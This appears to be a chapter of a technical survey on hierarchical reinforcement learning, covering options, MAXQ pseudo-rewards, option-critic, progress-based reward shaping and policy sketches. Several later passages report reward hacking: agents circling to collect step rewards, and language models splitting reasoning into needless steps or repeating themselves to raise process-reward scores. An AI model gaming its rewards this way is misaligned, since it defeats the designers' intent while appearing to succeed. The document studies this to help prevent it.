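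Suppose a bus trip takes three steps, each with a reward of −1, and always ends in San Francisco. With γ = 0.9, the trip's discounted reward r is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the discounted probability p of ending in San Francisco is 0.9³ = 0.729. If being in San Francisco is worth 10, the trip is worth −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. If one of the steps is buying a ticket, the purchase affects this value only through its reward and what it makes possible later.

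### Complete behaviours, partial programs and subtasks

If a designer writes an option by hand, including its policy, the learner has nothing to decide until the option ends. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich notes that complete policies can be hard to write in realistic problems, and compares this approach with two others that require the designer to specify less.

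One way to specify part of a behaviour is to write a program that leaves some decisions to the learner. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* describes such programs, called *hierarchical abstract machines*. Depending on its internal state, a machine carries out an action, calls another machine, stops and returns control to its caller, or, in a *choice state*, lets the learner decide what happens next. A machine that only ever lets the learner choose between moving right and moving down rules out every policy that moves up or left.

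Parr and Russell tested a larger machine on a maze with about 3,600 states. At corners and intersections, the learner chose a direction. When it met an obstacle, it chose between ways of backing off and ways of following the wall. The machine fixed the rest of its behaviour. After 270,000 iterations, the learner performed as well as Q-learning, a standard method, did without the machine after 9,000,000. The method converges to the best policy consistent with the machine, which may not be the best policy for the maze.

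Andre and Russell's *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* added features of ordinary programming languages, such as memory variables and subroutines with parameters. Their later language, ALisp, is essentially Lisp with choice points. Their 2002 paper, *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, shows how a learner can ignore irrelevant parts of the state and still find the hierarchically optimal policy, meaning the best policy that the program allows.

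In Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends, how good each way of ending it is, and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use. The learner works out the policy. The programmer doesn't have to describe a course of action, but does have to guess the relative worth of the possible end states. MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, though not necessarily for the whole task.

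The table applies the three schemes to the bus trip.

| Scheme | What the designer writes | What the reward decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written option | Board, buy a ticket from the driver, ride, get out | Whether to take the bus |
| Partial program | The same trip, with a choice between buying at the counter and from the driver | Whether to take the bus and where to buy the ticket |
| MAXQ subtask | Boarding, buying, riding and getting out as allowed actions, and arrival as the end condition | Whether to take the bus, the order of the actions, and whether to buy a ticket at all |

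If a ticket costs money and nothing else in the problem depends on it, a MAXQ learner will ride without one. The designer could make holding a ticket part of the end condition, but a passenger who bought one just before reaching San Francisco would still satisfy that condition.

### Counting the policies

Take a grid of 25 cells in which an agent can move in four directions. A deterministic policy assigns one move to each cell, so there are

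4²⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

policies. Now suppose a designer writes two fixed options, which start in any of three cells and always end in one of those cells or at the goal. If the agent starts in one of the three cells and may use only these options, it has one choice between two options in each cell, which leaves 2³ = 8 policies. Whatever the reward is, the agent will follow one of these eight, and the designer can check them all.

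The eight may not include the best of the original policies. Sutton and colleagues show how this can happen in a grid of four rooms, where each option takes the agent to a doorway. The options work well when the goal is in a doorway, but none of them ends in the middle of a room. The agent reaches a goal there only by chance, because a third of its moves go in an unintended direction.

The usual remedy is to add the primitive actions back as one-step options. In the 25-cell grid, the agent then has four choices in 22 of the cells and six in the other three:

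4²² × 6³ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵

That is more than three times as many policies as there were without options. They include all the original policies, so the options no longer rule anything out and the original optimum is available again.

Options still affect learning and planning. With the goal in the middle of a room, a planner that used both doorway options and primitive actions had nearly correct values for the whole grid after four rounds of calculation. With primitive actions alone, it would have had values only for cells within a few steps of the goal. Options can also slow planning. Sutton and colleagues cite a result by Hauskrecht and others that this may happen when the initial value estimates are too optimistic.

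If a designer wants passengers to pay, adding the primitive actions affects more than speed, because it can let the agent travel without a ticket. Suppose arriving in San Francisco is worth 100 points, a ticket costs 40, and there is no discounting. An agent that can travel only by the hand-written bus option always pays and scores 60. If it can also board, ride and get out as separate actions, it can skip the ticket and score 100. The paid trip is then only a suggestion, like a method in GoDeL, and a learner that finds the best policy will not take it.

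### Stopping an option early

An agent can depart from its options even without the primitive actions if it may stop an option before the stopping rule applies. Let Q^μ(*s*, *o*) be the value of continuing with option *o* in state *s*. Under *interruption*, the agent drops the option whenever

Q^μ(*s*, *o*) < V^μ(*s*)

that is, whenever it expects more reward from choosing again. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected reward from any state, and raises it from every state where the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

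In one experiment, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which takes it straight towards a landmark. The best route that follows every option to its end takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt an option, it turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and arrives in 474 steps. The best route using primitive actions takes 425 steps.

Cutting the corners is an improvement if the landmarks are only there to help with navigation. But if one of them is a checkpoint where a robot has to stop for inspection, the shorter route may miss the inspection. The original options would have taken the robot to the checkpoint even though the inspection isn't part of the reward.

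The same thing can happen on the bus. Suppose one option boards and buys a ticket, and another, which may start anywhere on the bus, rides to San Francisco. A traveller who starts at the station and completes each option always pays. If options can be interrupted, the traveller boards and then compares continuing with the first option, which is worth 60 because the ticket is not yet paid for, with switching to the second, which is worth 100. The traveller switches and rides free, although neither option was written for fare-dodging. The designer can prevent this by letting the riding option start only when the traveller has a ticket.

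Sutton and colleagues describe interruption as a "nearly free improvement" once the agent knows the value of each option. Dietterich adds that learning these values takes extra work, because an agent that may interrupt its subtasks needs high-level values for every state, while one that always completes them needs values only for states where a subtask can begin or end.

### How much reward commitment costs

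An agent can learn a policy on the assumption that it will complete its options, then interrupt them when it uses the policy. It could also learn a different policy from the start, knowing that it will be able to switch options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the gains from these two changes. Their example is a small grid in which each step has a reward of −1, so a total of −8 means eight steps on average.

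| What the policy was optimised for | Completing each subtask | Choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Completing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that is trained to complete each subtask, and does so, scores −12. Letting it choose a subtask again at every step saves one step, a difference Liu and Jing call the *execution* loss. Optimising the policy for this freedom saves three more steps, which they call the *policy* loss. The worst score, −14, comes from a policy that relies on switching between subtasks but has to complete each one.

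Liu and Jing prove that, in any two-level hierarchy, choosing again at every step does at least as well as the agent's original way of using the top-level policy, if the policy was optimal for that original use. This can fail in deeper hierarchies because lower-level subtasks may have their own rewards. Liu and Jing therefore add a condition on which subtasks each level can call, and give a counterexample where the condition does not hold.

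Their main experiments use four or eight learned options in the four-room grid, with two kinds of random movement, each at three probabilities. Choosing an option again at every step, instead of completing each one, shortened the average route in all twelve settings, and training for this shortened it further. In one setting with eight options, the average route took 28.9 steps when the agent completed each option, 23.4 when it chose again at every step, and 16.8 after training for this. Some of the other differences were small compared with the variation between policies.

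The results for simulated robots were mixed. In one task, letting an ant-like robot choose again raised its success rate from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent without retraining. In three other tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage points. For a simulated running robot with two options, a second stage of training that allowed switching at every step improved the average return by 0.54 per cent.

Commitment was still useful during learning. In the four-room settings that Liu and Jing highlight, agents that switched freely from the start learned less well, probably because following an option for several steps takes an agent to places it would seldom reach one move at a time. All three of their methods therefore have the agent complete its options early in training. Two drop this requirement only after training, and the third drops it partway through.

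That makes sense if options are only a means of earning reward. Liu and Jing measure both losses in reward, so they count a robot's required stop for inspection as an execution loss. A designer who wanted the inspection would regard the extra steps as part of the job.

### Why learned options collapse

A designer can also let the agent learn the options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method in which the designer sets only the number of options. The agent learns their policies and stopping rules from the reward for the whole task, and every option may start in any state.

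To adjust a stopping rule, *option-critic* uses the difference between continuing and choosing again:

A(*s*, *o*) = Q(*s*, *o*) − V(*s*)

Learning makes the option more likely to stop in states where A is negative and less likely to stop where A is positive. But when the agent always chooses the best option, V(*s*) equals the largest of the Q values, so A is never above zero. Learning can then only raise the probability of stopping or leave it unchanged, and the options get shorter over time. Bacon and colleagues expected this, since primitive actions are enough to solve any such problem. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to A so that an option almost as good as the best one would continue.

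Some of the learned options were easy to interpret. In the four-room grid, they tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, explain the added margin. Choosing an option takes computation, so they penalise the agent for switching by a *deliberation cost* η, which replaces A with A + η in the learning rule. In their Atari experiments without this penalty, the termination probability soon rose to 100 per cent, and every option lasted one step. When they added it, an agent playing the maze game Amidar kept its options for long stretches and changed them mostly at intersections.

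The size of the cost greatly affects performance. In one version of the method, a cost of 0.02 improved the final score in all four games, including from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. Another version, with a cost of 0.005, scored zero in Hero. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, and *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) criticises the cost as hard to interpret.

Options can also collapse in the opposite way, where the agent uses one option for the whole task. If a single option's policy is good in every state, dividing the work among several brings no extra reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Interest Option Critic, which addresses this by learning where each option should start, so that different options can serve different parts of the task. The termination critic instead trains options to end in predictable states.

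Switching costs can keep options from collapsing into single steps, but they can also cause the opposite collapse, in which the agent rarely switches. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several switching costs in the four-room grid. With ordinary option-critic, options lasted 1.46 steps on average. With a cost that depends on how long an option has been running, they lasted 27.28 steps and the agent switched about once per journey, but the average journey grew from 26.56 steps to 68.67.

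Ammoura and colleagues instead set the cost according to how much better the current option is than the best alternative, so it falls to zero when another option is at least as good. Options then lasted 2.99 steps on average, and journeys took 19.11. In a pinball task where the goal moved halfway through training, their agent succeeded in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18 per cent with a fixed cost. Results varied widely across the ten runs.

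They also considered letting the agent learn the switching cost by maximising its total reward minus that cost. This drives the cost to zero, because a positive cost can only reduce the total. The designer therefore has to give the agent a separate reason to keep options going. Even then, an option that lasts need not correspond to a task a person would recognise, and Ammoura and colleagues note that their results are not evidence that it does.

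## What goes wrong when each subtask is optimised on its own?

To improve one subtask's policy on its own, a learner needs a measure of how well that subtask went. In MAXQ, the designer supplies part of this measure as a *pseudo-reward*, a number for each state in which the subtask can end. The learner looks for the policy that maximises the ordinary reward earned during the subtask plus the pseudo-reward at its end. Every subtask's policy can be optimal by this measure while the task as a whole goes badly.

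### Adding up the value of a task

MAXQ splits the value of a task into the value of whatever the agent does next and the value of finishing afterwards:

Q(*i*, *s*, *a*) = V(*a*, *s*) + C(*i*, *s*, *a*)

Here *i* is the parent task, and *a* is the child, either a smaller subtask or a primitive action, that the agent chooses in state *s*. V(*a*, *s*) is the expected reward while the child runs. C(*i*, *s*, *a*), the *completion value*, is the expected reward from when the child ends until the parent ends. If the child has children of its own, its value splits in the same way, and so on down to a single primitive action.

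Dietterich's example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, which must drive to a passenger, pick them up, drive to their destination and put them down. Each action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. The whole task consists of two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate. Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves further on. The value of this state is the sum of four terms:

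| Term | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving north | −1 | The next action |
| Completing Navigate after the move | 0 | Nothing, because the taxi has arrived |
| Completing Get after Navigate | −1 | Picking up the passenger |
| Completing the whole task after Get | 12 | Seven moves, putting the passenger down, and the 20 for the delivery |

−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

Counting directly gives the same answer, since the trip takes ten actions and earns 20.

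The agent should drive to a given place the same way whether or not it has a passenger. It can therefore learn Navigate once, use it in both Get and Put, and ignore the passenger while driving. Much of MAXQ's advantage comes from letting subtasks ignore details that don't affect them. If every subtask kept track of the full state, MAXQ would need to store 14,000 values for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

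But Navigate's policy depends only on the first two terms in the table, so the 12 points for the rest of the job don't affect how the taxi drives to the passenger. This does no harm here, because Navigate can end in only one place.

### Two doors

MAXQ finds a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of its child subtasks. This policy may get less reward on the whole task than the hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best the hierarchy allows.

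Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that starts in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move earns a reward of -1. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room, and the other ends when it reaches the goal. The robot is 2 steps from the goal after coming through the upper door and 6 steps away after coming through the lower one. The designer gives both exits a pseudo-reward of 0, since either one gets the robot out of the room.

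Suppose the robot is 3 steps from leaving by the upper door and 1 step from leaving by the lower one.

| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The best policy for Exit takes the lower door, and the second subtask then follows the shortest path from there to the goal. Each policy is optimal for its own subtask, but the trip takes seven steps instead of five. The hierarchy allows the five-step route, so the combined policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

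Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one fix the problem. Leaving by the upper door now scores −3 − 2 = −5, and leaving by the lower door scores −1 − 6 = −7. But the designer must know what happens after Exit ends to set these numbers. If someone moves the goal to the bottom of the right-hand room, the same pseudo-rewards can send the robot through the wrong door.

MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards out of the parent's calculation. The −2 stands for two steps that the robot will be penalised for later anyway, so a parent that included it in the value of Exit would count those steps twice. The algorithm therefore learns two completion values for each subtask. It uses the one that includes the pseudo-reward to choose actions inside the subtask, and the parent uses the one without it.

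The gap can be much larger than two steps. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) gives the taxi a fuel tank in a similar two-room problem. The taxi can refuel only in the left-hand room, and each move with an empty tank incurs an extra penalty of 10. The recursively optimal policy leaves by the nearer door without refuelling and scores −50. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels first, leaves by the other door and scores 3.

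### Subtasks that succeed for ever

Designers can also get the end condition wrong. Suppose the robot in the two rooms can now also move west, and the designer reuses the left-hand room's end condition for the right-hand room. The second subtask succeeds if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich calls this "a very natural definition", but a door is closer than the goal from all but a few squares near the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. Exit starts again there and returns it to the right-hand room. The robot walks back and forth for ever, completing a subtask each time.

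Dietterich's remedy is to define a subtask's success separately from its ending. A *termination predicate* tests whether the subtask is over, and a *goal predicate* tests whether it ended in the right way. An ending that passes the second test gets a pseudo-reward of 0, and any other ending gets a fixed penalty, such as −100. If reaching the goal is the only ending that passes, the robot gains nothing by leaving the room.

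This worked very well on Dietterich's test problems, but the penalty has to be large enough. A robot that is 150 steps from the goal and one step from a door would still leave, because −101 is better than −150. Goal predicates also don't solve the original two-door problem, since both doors are successful ways to end Exit.

The same kind of mistake appeared in the maze that Parr and Russell used to test abstract machines. Dietterich wrote a subtask for travelling along a hallway to an intersection, and had to specify a different intersection from the one where the agent started. Otherwise the agent would always take one step back, because that was the easiest way to reach an intersection. Parr and Russell's method doesn't need this condition because it evaluates every choice by its effect on the whole task, and a step back doesn't help the agent get out of the maze.

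### Giving a subtask the value of what comes next

A program can estimate the right pseudo-rewards instead of relying on the designer. Dietterich describes a method that Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin published in 1995. It starts with a guess for each exit, solves all the subtasks, computes each exit's value under the resulting policies, and repeats the process with these values. In the two rooms, a first guess of 0 for both doors produces the seven-step route. Under the second subtask's policy, the doors are worth −2 and −6, and using these values in the next round produces the five-step route. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve every subtask again in each round, which can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

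The language ALisp adds a third term to the value of a choice:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward while the chosen action or subroutine runs, Q_c is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Q_e is all the reward after that. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) explains that learning Q_e makes hierarchical optimality possible but is difficult. When a taxi driver chooses which way to turn, Q_e includes the fares of the current passenger and every later one, so it may depend on nearly every fact about the world.

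Marthi and colleagues instead have the parent pass its values for the possible end states down to the child, which learns how likely each of its choices is to lead to each end state. They tested this on a taxi that can choose between two passengers, a problem with 15,552 states. Their method learned slightly faster than one that learned Q_e directly, and both did better than a recursively optimal learner, which took generous passengers to remote places too often because it ignored where the taxi would have to look for its next fare.

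A subtask can safely ignore what comes next if every choice leads to the same end state, because the value of that state then can't affect which choice is best. The taxi's Navigate subtask meets this condition until fuel is added to the problem. Different routes then leave different amounts of fuel, so the route matters to later subtasks.

Schultink and colleagues have the parent give the child a subsidy for ending in a better state. The subsidy is the value of that state to the parent minus the value of the worst state the child could end in. In the two rooms, it would be 4 for the upper door and 0 for the lower one. Their program learned the better policy in the two-room fuel problem, though they have no proof that it always will. In a larger taxi problem with fuel, where they believe the two kinds of optimality hardly differ, it did no better than MAXQ and learned more slowly.

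All these methods make subtasks harder to reuse. With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit depends only on the robot's position, so the same policy works in any building with the same left-hand room, even if it isn't always the best one. With accurate exit values, Exit also depends on where the goal is, so the learner has to store more or solve Exit again for each new use. In the fuel problem, a recursively optimal learner can ignore the fuel gauge and still converge to the same policy, but a hierarchically optimal one can't. Liu and Jing's framework allows both approaches, since the reward for leaving a subtask can be either the parent's value for the state it ends in or zero.

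Recent AI systems that combine several components have the same problem. *Optimas* (2025) trains a reward function for each component, which should rank the component's outputs by the expected results for the whole system. To compare two outputs, it runs the later components on each and averages the results. Whenever the system changes, it has to collect new comparisons, because an output that suited the old version of a later component may not suit the new one.

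Accurate exit values make a subtask serve the reward for the whole task, which may not be what the designer intended. Suppose inspectors in San Francisco fine passengers who arrive without a ticket. A bus subtask with pseudo-rewards of 0 would not buy a ticket, while one with accurate exit values would buy it if the expected fine were higher than the fare. Without inspectors, arriving with a ticket is worth no more than arriving without one, so even a hierarchically optimal agent would not buy a ticket.

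### Collecting subgoal rewards without doing the task

MAXQ gives a pseudo-reward only when a subtask ends. Many recent systems reward progress at every step, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives a learner little guidance. Rewarding each step creates new ways to earn reward without finishing the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) retells a well-known example in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never completed the race.

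In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards for an agent that must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. One version gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but reaching the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes. Over ten runs, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no extra rewards, and 58.3 per cent with rewards that the model wrote in one attempt. The success rate with the model's rewards varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points.

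Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its rewards up to three times. After each trial of 500 episodes, a program checked for signs of trouble, such as a high average reward with a success rate below 20 per cent, and reported them to the model. The success rate rose to 97.6 per cent. The revisions may not explain the whole increase, because the instructions for this version also included warnings about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same instructions, they found no statistically reliable advantage for revision on either of two tasks with any of three language models. The program's warnings about high reward and low success could also be false alarms. In a small test on another task, agents did better without them.

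Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in simulated robot arms. They asked GPT-4o to divide each task into subtasks and write a function Φ(*s*) that measures overall progress in state *s*. When they used Φ itself as the reward at every step, the total reward per episode kept rising, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. Their full method instead rewards the change in progress,

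γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

and adds a bonus for success. It avoided the decline, and solved some tasks nearly every time where the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

To see why this helps, suppose a robot hovers near the end of a task with Φ = 0.9, and γ is 0.99. If the reward is Φ, hovering earns 0.9 per step. If the reward is the change, hovering earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted changes cancel except at the two ends:

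Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If we count progress as zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for any such function Φ. The technique is called *potential-based shaping*.

Details of the formula matter. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) points out that rewarding Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), without the γ, can make a robot stay in a safe but unfinished state instead of risking an attempt to complete the task. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards climbing whenever the robot exceeds its previous maximum height. If the same rule applied to disposing of the old bulb, a robot could carry it almost to the crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the reward.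 For this step, the benchmark therefore rewards changes in the bulb's distance from its target instead.

Leaving out subgoal rewards also causes problems. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot has to open a case, handle the pods and close the case again before putting it away. The full reward had one part for progress within a stage and another for completing a stage. Average coverage of the stages by the end of the sequence was 80 per cent without the progress part and 76 per cent without the completion part. Removing the completion part left the robot little reason to finish a stage rather than stay near its end. Without either part, coverage was 60 per cent, and the robot often skipped the pods and immediately put the closed case away, since a closed case looks much the same before and after the work.

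Language models rewarded for individual reasoning steps have found similar shortcuts. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 per cent of the reward depended on the average score of the steps and 60 per cent on the verdict on the solution. The models learned to split simple operations into many needless steps. If a solution has one right step and one wrong one, the average is 0.5. Splitting the right step into nine raises the average to 0.9, which adds 0.16 to the reward without improving the solution. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describe models that got higher step rewards by repeating themselves while their results got worse. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising after the agents' success rate had begun to fall. Training several reward models on different parts of the data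 didn't help, because all their scores rose together.

A designer can limit these shortcuts by making step rewards depend on the final result. *OpenReward* (2025) rewards a model for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for tool use whether or not the judgement was correct, and too little when it was rewarded for the final judgement alone.

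Another safeguard is to keep the step rewards small. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, train software agents with a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure, adjusted for whether the agent meets the conditions for each stage of its work. They warn that an agent might rerun the same test several times just to satisfy a condition that asks for repeated attempts. A completed stage therefore adds at most 0.2 in a failed run, for a total of −0.8, while a failed stage in a successful run subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.5. Separate checks for suspicious behaviour, such as repeated commands, can only reduce the reward.

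*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the original ranking is preserved. On tasks so hard that every attempt fails, a reward that only preserves that ranking gives an agent no lasting reason to prefer a nearly complete attempt to a useless one. *Tev* instead rewards partial progress for its own sake, and relies on testing the scoring program against cheating strategies. None of those strategies earned any reward, but the tests can't rule out strategies that nobody has tried.

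## Can a learner work out what the steps mean from their names alone?

A learner using policy sketches gets only the subtask names and a reward for finishing the task, so nobody has to write a reward for each subtask. The sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed", and the one for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench". The learner treats the names as arbitrary symbols and would learn just as well if McDermott's G0034 replaced "get wood". It can tell from these two sketches only that both tasks begin with the same step.

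### One subpolicy for each name

Andreas and colleagues give each name its own neural network, called a subpolicy. At every time step, the current subpolicy picks either a primitive action or STOP, which passes control to the subpolicy for the next name in the sketch. A subpolicy is therefore an option that can start in any state and learns its own stopping rule. Making planks and making sticks both use the same "get wood" network, so practice at either task changes how the agent performs both.

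Training tries to raise the total expected reward over all tasks. Each action *a* that the agent takes in state *s* during task τ, under the name *b*, changes the subpolicy π_b in proportion to

∇ log π_b(*a* | *s*) × (*q* − c_τ(*s*))

The first factor is the change in the network's weights that would make the action more likely. In the second factor, *q* is the discounted reward that followed the action, and c_τ(*s*), the *critic*, estimates how much reward usually follows from that state. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than usual, and less likely if it led to less. Each task has its own critic because the same state can be worth different amounts in different tasks. An agent at the workbench with wood has almost finished if it is making sticks, but not if it is making planks.

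An untrained agent would almost never complete a task with four or five named steps by chance, so it would have no reward to learn from. Training therefore starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8 out of 1. The agent practises most on the current tasks it does worst.

### What the agents learned

Andreas and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments. In a crafting world modelled on Minecraft, an agent collects materials and turns them into objects. In a maze, it picks up keys and passes through doors to reach a particular room. In the third, a four-legged robot walks along a winding cliff path, and the step names are compass directions. The agent gets a reward only for finishing the task, except on the cliff, where it also gets a small reward for progress and a penalty for falling off.

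In all three environments, the agents with one subpolicy per name learned faster and earned more reward than four alternatives. The table gives completion rates in the crafting world for three of the alternatives. The fourth, a neural version of Parr and Russell's abstract machines, also did considerably worse.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
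| One subpolicy per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One policy for all tasks, with the sketch as an input | 49% | 1% | – |
| A separate policy for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic, without sketches | 47% | – | 42% |

When a new task came with a sketch, the agent ran its existing subpolicies in the new order without further training. It learned by trial and error which subpolicies to use for tasks that had no sketch. When Andreas and colleagues replaced the critics used in training with a single constant for all tasks and states, the agents reached less than half the performance after three million episodes.

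The 77 per cent is the best evidence that the subpolicies do what their names suggest. But it comes from only two new tasks, and the agent had already practised one of them. The sketch for making an axe, "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", is also the start of the sketch for getting a gem, which was a training task. Making a bed is a better test because it requires going from the toolshed to the grass and then to the workbench, and no training task includes either transition. If the agent tried both tasks equally often and always made the axe, it must still have made the bed in 54 per cent of attempts to average 77.

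This work is now out of date as a demonstration of what agents can do, but systems such as *MobiAgent* (2026) still use its layout. *MobiAgent* controls a robot with a separate action network for each of five named skills, including picking up and pouring. However, it trains these networks on clips that each show one skill, so its learner doesn't have to discover where a skill begins and ends.

### Counting the cuts

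A sketch for a single task rules out almost nothing on its own. A subpolicy may take any actions and stop at any point, so the learner can divide any successful run among the named steps.

Suppose an agent makes planks in ten steps, and each of the two names covers at least one step. The boundary between "get wood" and "use toolshed" can come after any of the first nine steps, so there are 9 ways to cut the run. In general, a run of *T* steps with *L* names has *T* − 1 places for *L* − 1 boundaries, which gives

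C(*T* − 1, *L* − 1) = (*T* − 1)! / ((*L* − 1)! × (*T* − *L*)!)

possible cuts.

Now suppose the agent also makes sticks, starting from the same state, and the first six steps are the same in both runs. After the sixth step, the agent has to turn towards the toolshed in one run and the workbench in the other. The "get wood" subpolicy receives no information about which task it belongs to, so it can't make the right turn in both. It must have stopped by then, which leaves 6 cuts.

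If the agent picks up the wood on the fourth step, three of these cuts fit the name "get wood", although they include up to two steps of walking. The other three end "get wood" too soon, so "use toolshed" and "use workbench" must both begin by picking up the wood. The agent makes the same planks and sticks and earns the same reward with all six cuts.

More tasks and more varied maps can narrow down what a step might mean. If the wood lies between the two stations, the runs head in different directions as soon as the agent has the wood, so "get wood" can't include any of the walk to a station. A task whose whole sketch is "get wood", with a reward for having wood, would force that subpolicy to pick it up. The crafting world has no such one-step tasks.

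Even a long list of tasks may not be enough to determine what a step means, because a subpolicy can behave differently in different states. For example, a learner travelling by bus might be given the sketch "board, buy ticket, ride, get out", with a reward for arriving minus whatever it spends. It does best if "buy ticket" stops immediately, without buying anything. If a second task is to visit a museum that admits only ticket holders, "buy ticket" has to produce a ticket at the museum, though it can still do nothing on the bus. A subpolicy that works this way gets more reward than one that always pays. It does both training tasks perfectly, but nothing in its training determines whether it will pay when someone uses it in a sketch for a train journey.

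The crafting tasks include a milder case. The sketch for getting gold ends with "use bridge", a name that appears in no other task. The agent is rewarded only when it has the gold, and no step follows "use bridge", so that step has to include collecting the gold. An agent sent over the bridge for some other purpose might still go for the gold.

### Meanings that no reward can tell apart

A learner can sometimes swap the meanings of two names. The sketches for making a bridge and getting gold both begin with "get iron, get wood, use factory". If these were the only training tasks, the agent could learn to fetch wood for "get iron" and iron for "get wood", since the factory needs both. Given the sketch for planks, it would then take iron to the toolshed instead of wood.

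Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this kind of mistake a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Such a model can predict everything correctly in training, even if the data cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. But the mistake can cause errors when someone uses the same concepts for another task. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), networks learned to misread handwritten digits in ways that gave correct sums in training but failed on multiplication.

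In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied this problem with a reinforcement learning agent that knows the rule for a task but not which images the rule's symbols refer to. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a patch of lava in any order. The three symbols can be matched to the three places in 3! = 6 ways, and all six predict the same reward for every possible walk. Five of them are wrong, but the agent can't discover this from experience with this task. Umili and colleagues call these wrong matches "unremovable" shortcuts and give an algorithm that finds them for a given rule.

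An author might want to run such a check before training, but it can be slow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended meaning is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

Adding tasks that treat the symbols differently can remove the symmetry. If the agent must reach an egg, then a pickaxe, then a door, while avoiding lava, the symbols are no longer interchangeable. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on sets of 10,000 such tasks, with a reward of 1 for satisfying a task, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise. In a grid world, the agents learned the symbols' meanings within the first 5 per cent of training. They then did about as well as agents that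 knew the meanings from the start, even on longer tasks they had never seen.

This is strong evidence that varied tasks can determine what names mean, though these names were easy to learn. Each symbol meant only that the agent was in a certain place, which a single image can show, whereas "get wood" covers a stretch of behaviour with a beginning and an end. Knowing the right meanings also doesn't guarantee success. In a second environment, where the agent moved continuously among coloured zones, Pannacci and colleagues found that it identified the zones with more than 95 per cent accuracy but still failed at tasks that required it to avoid one. Agents that knew the meanings in advance failed at these tasks too.

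### Names with demonstrations

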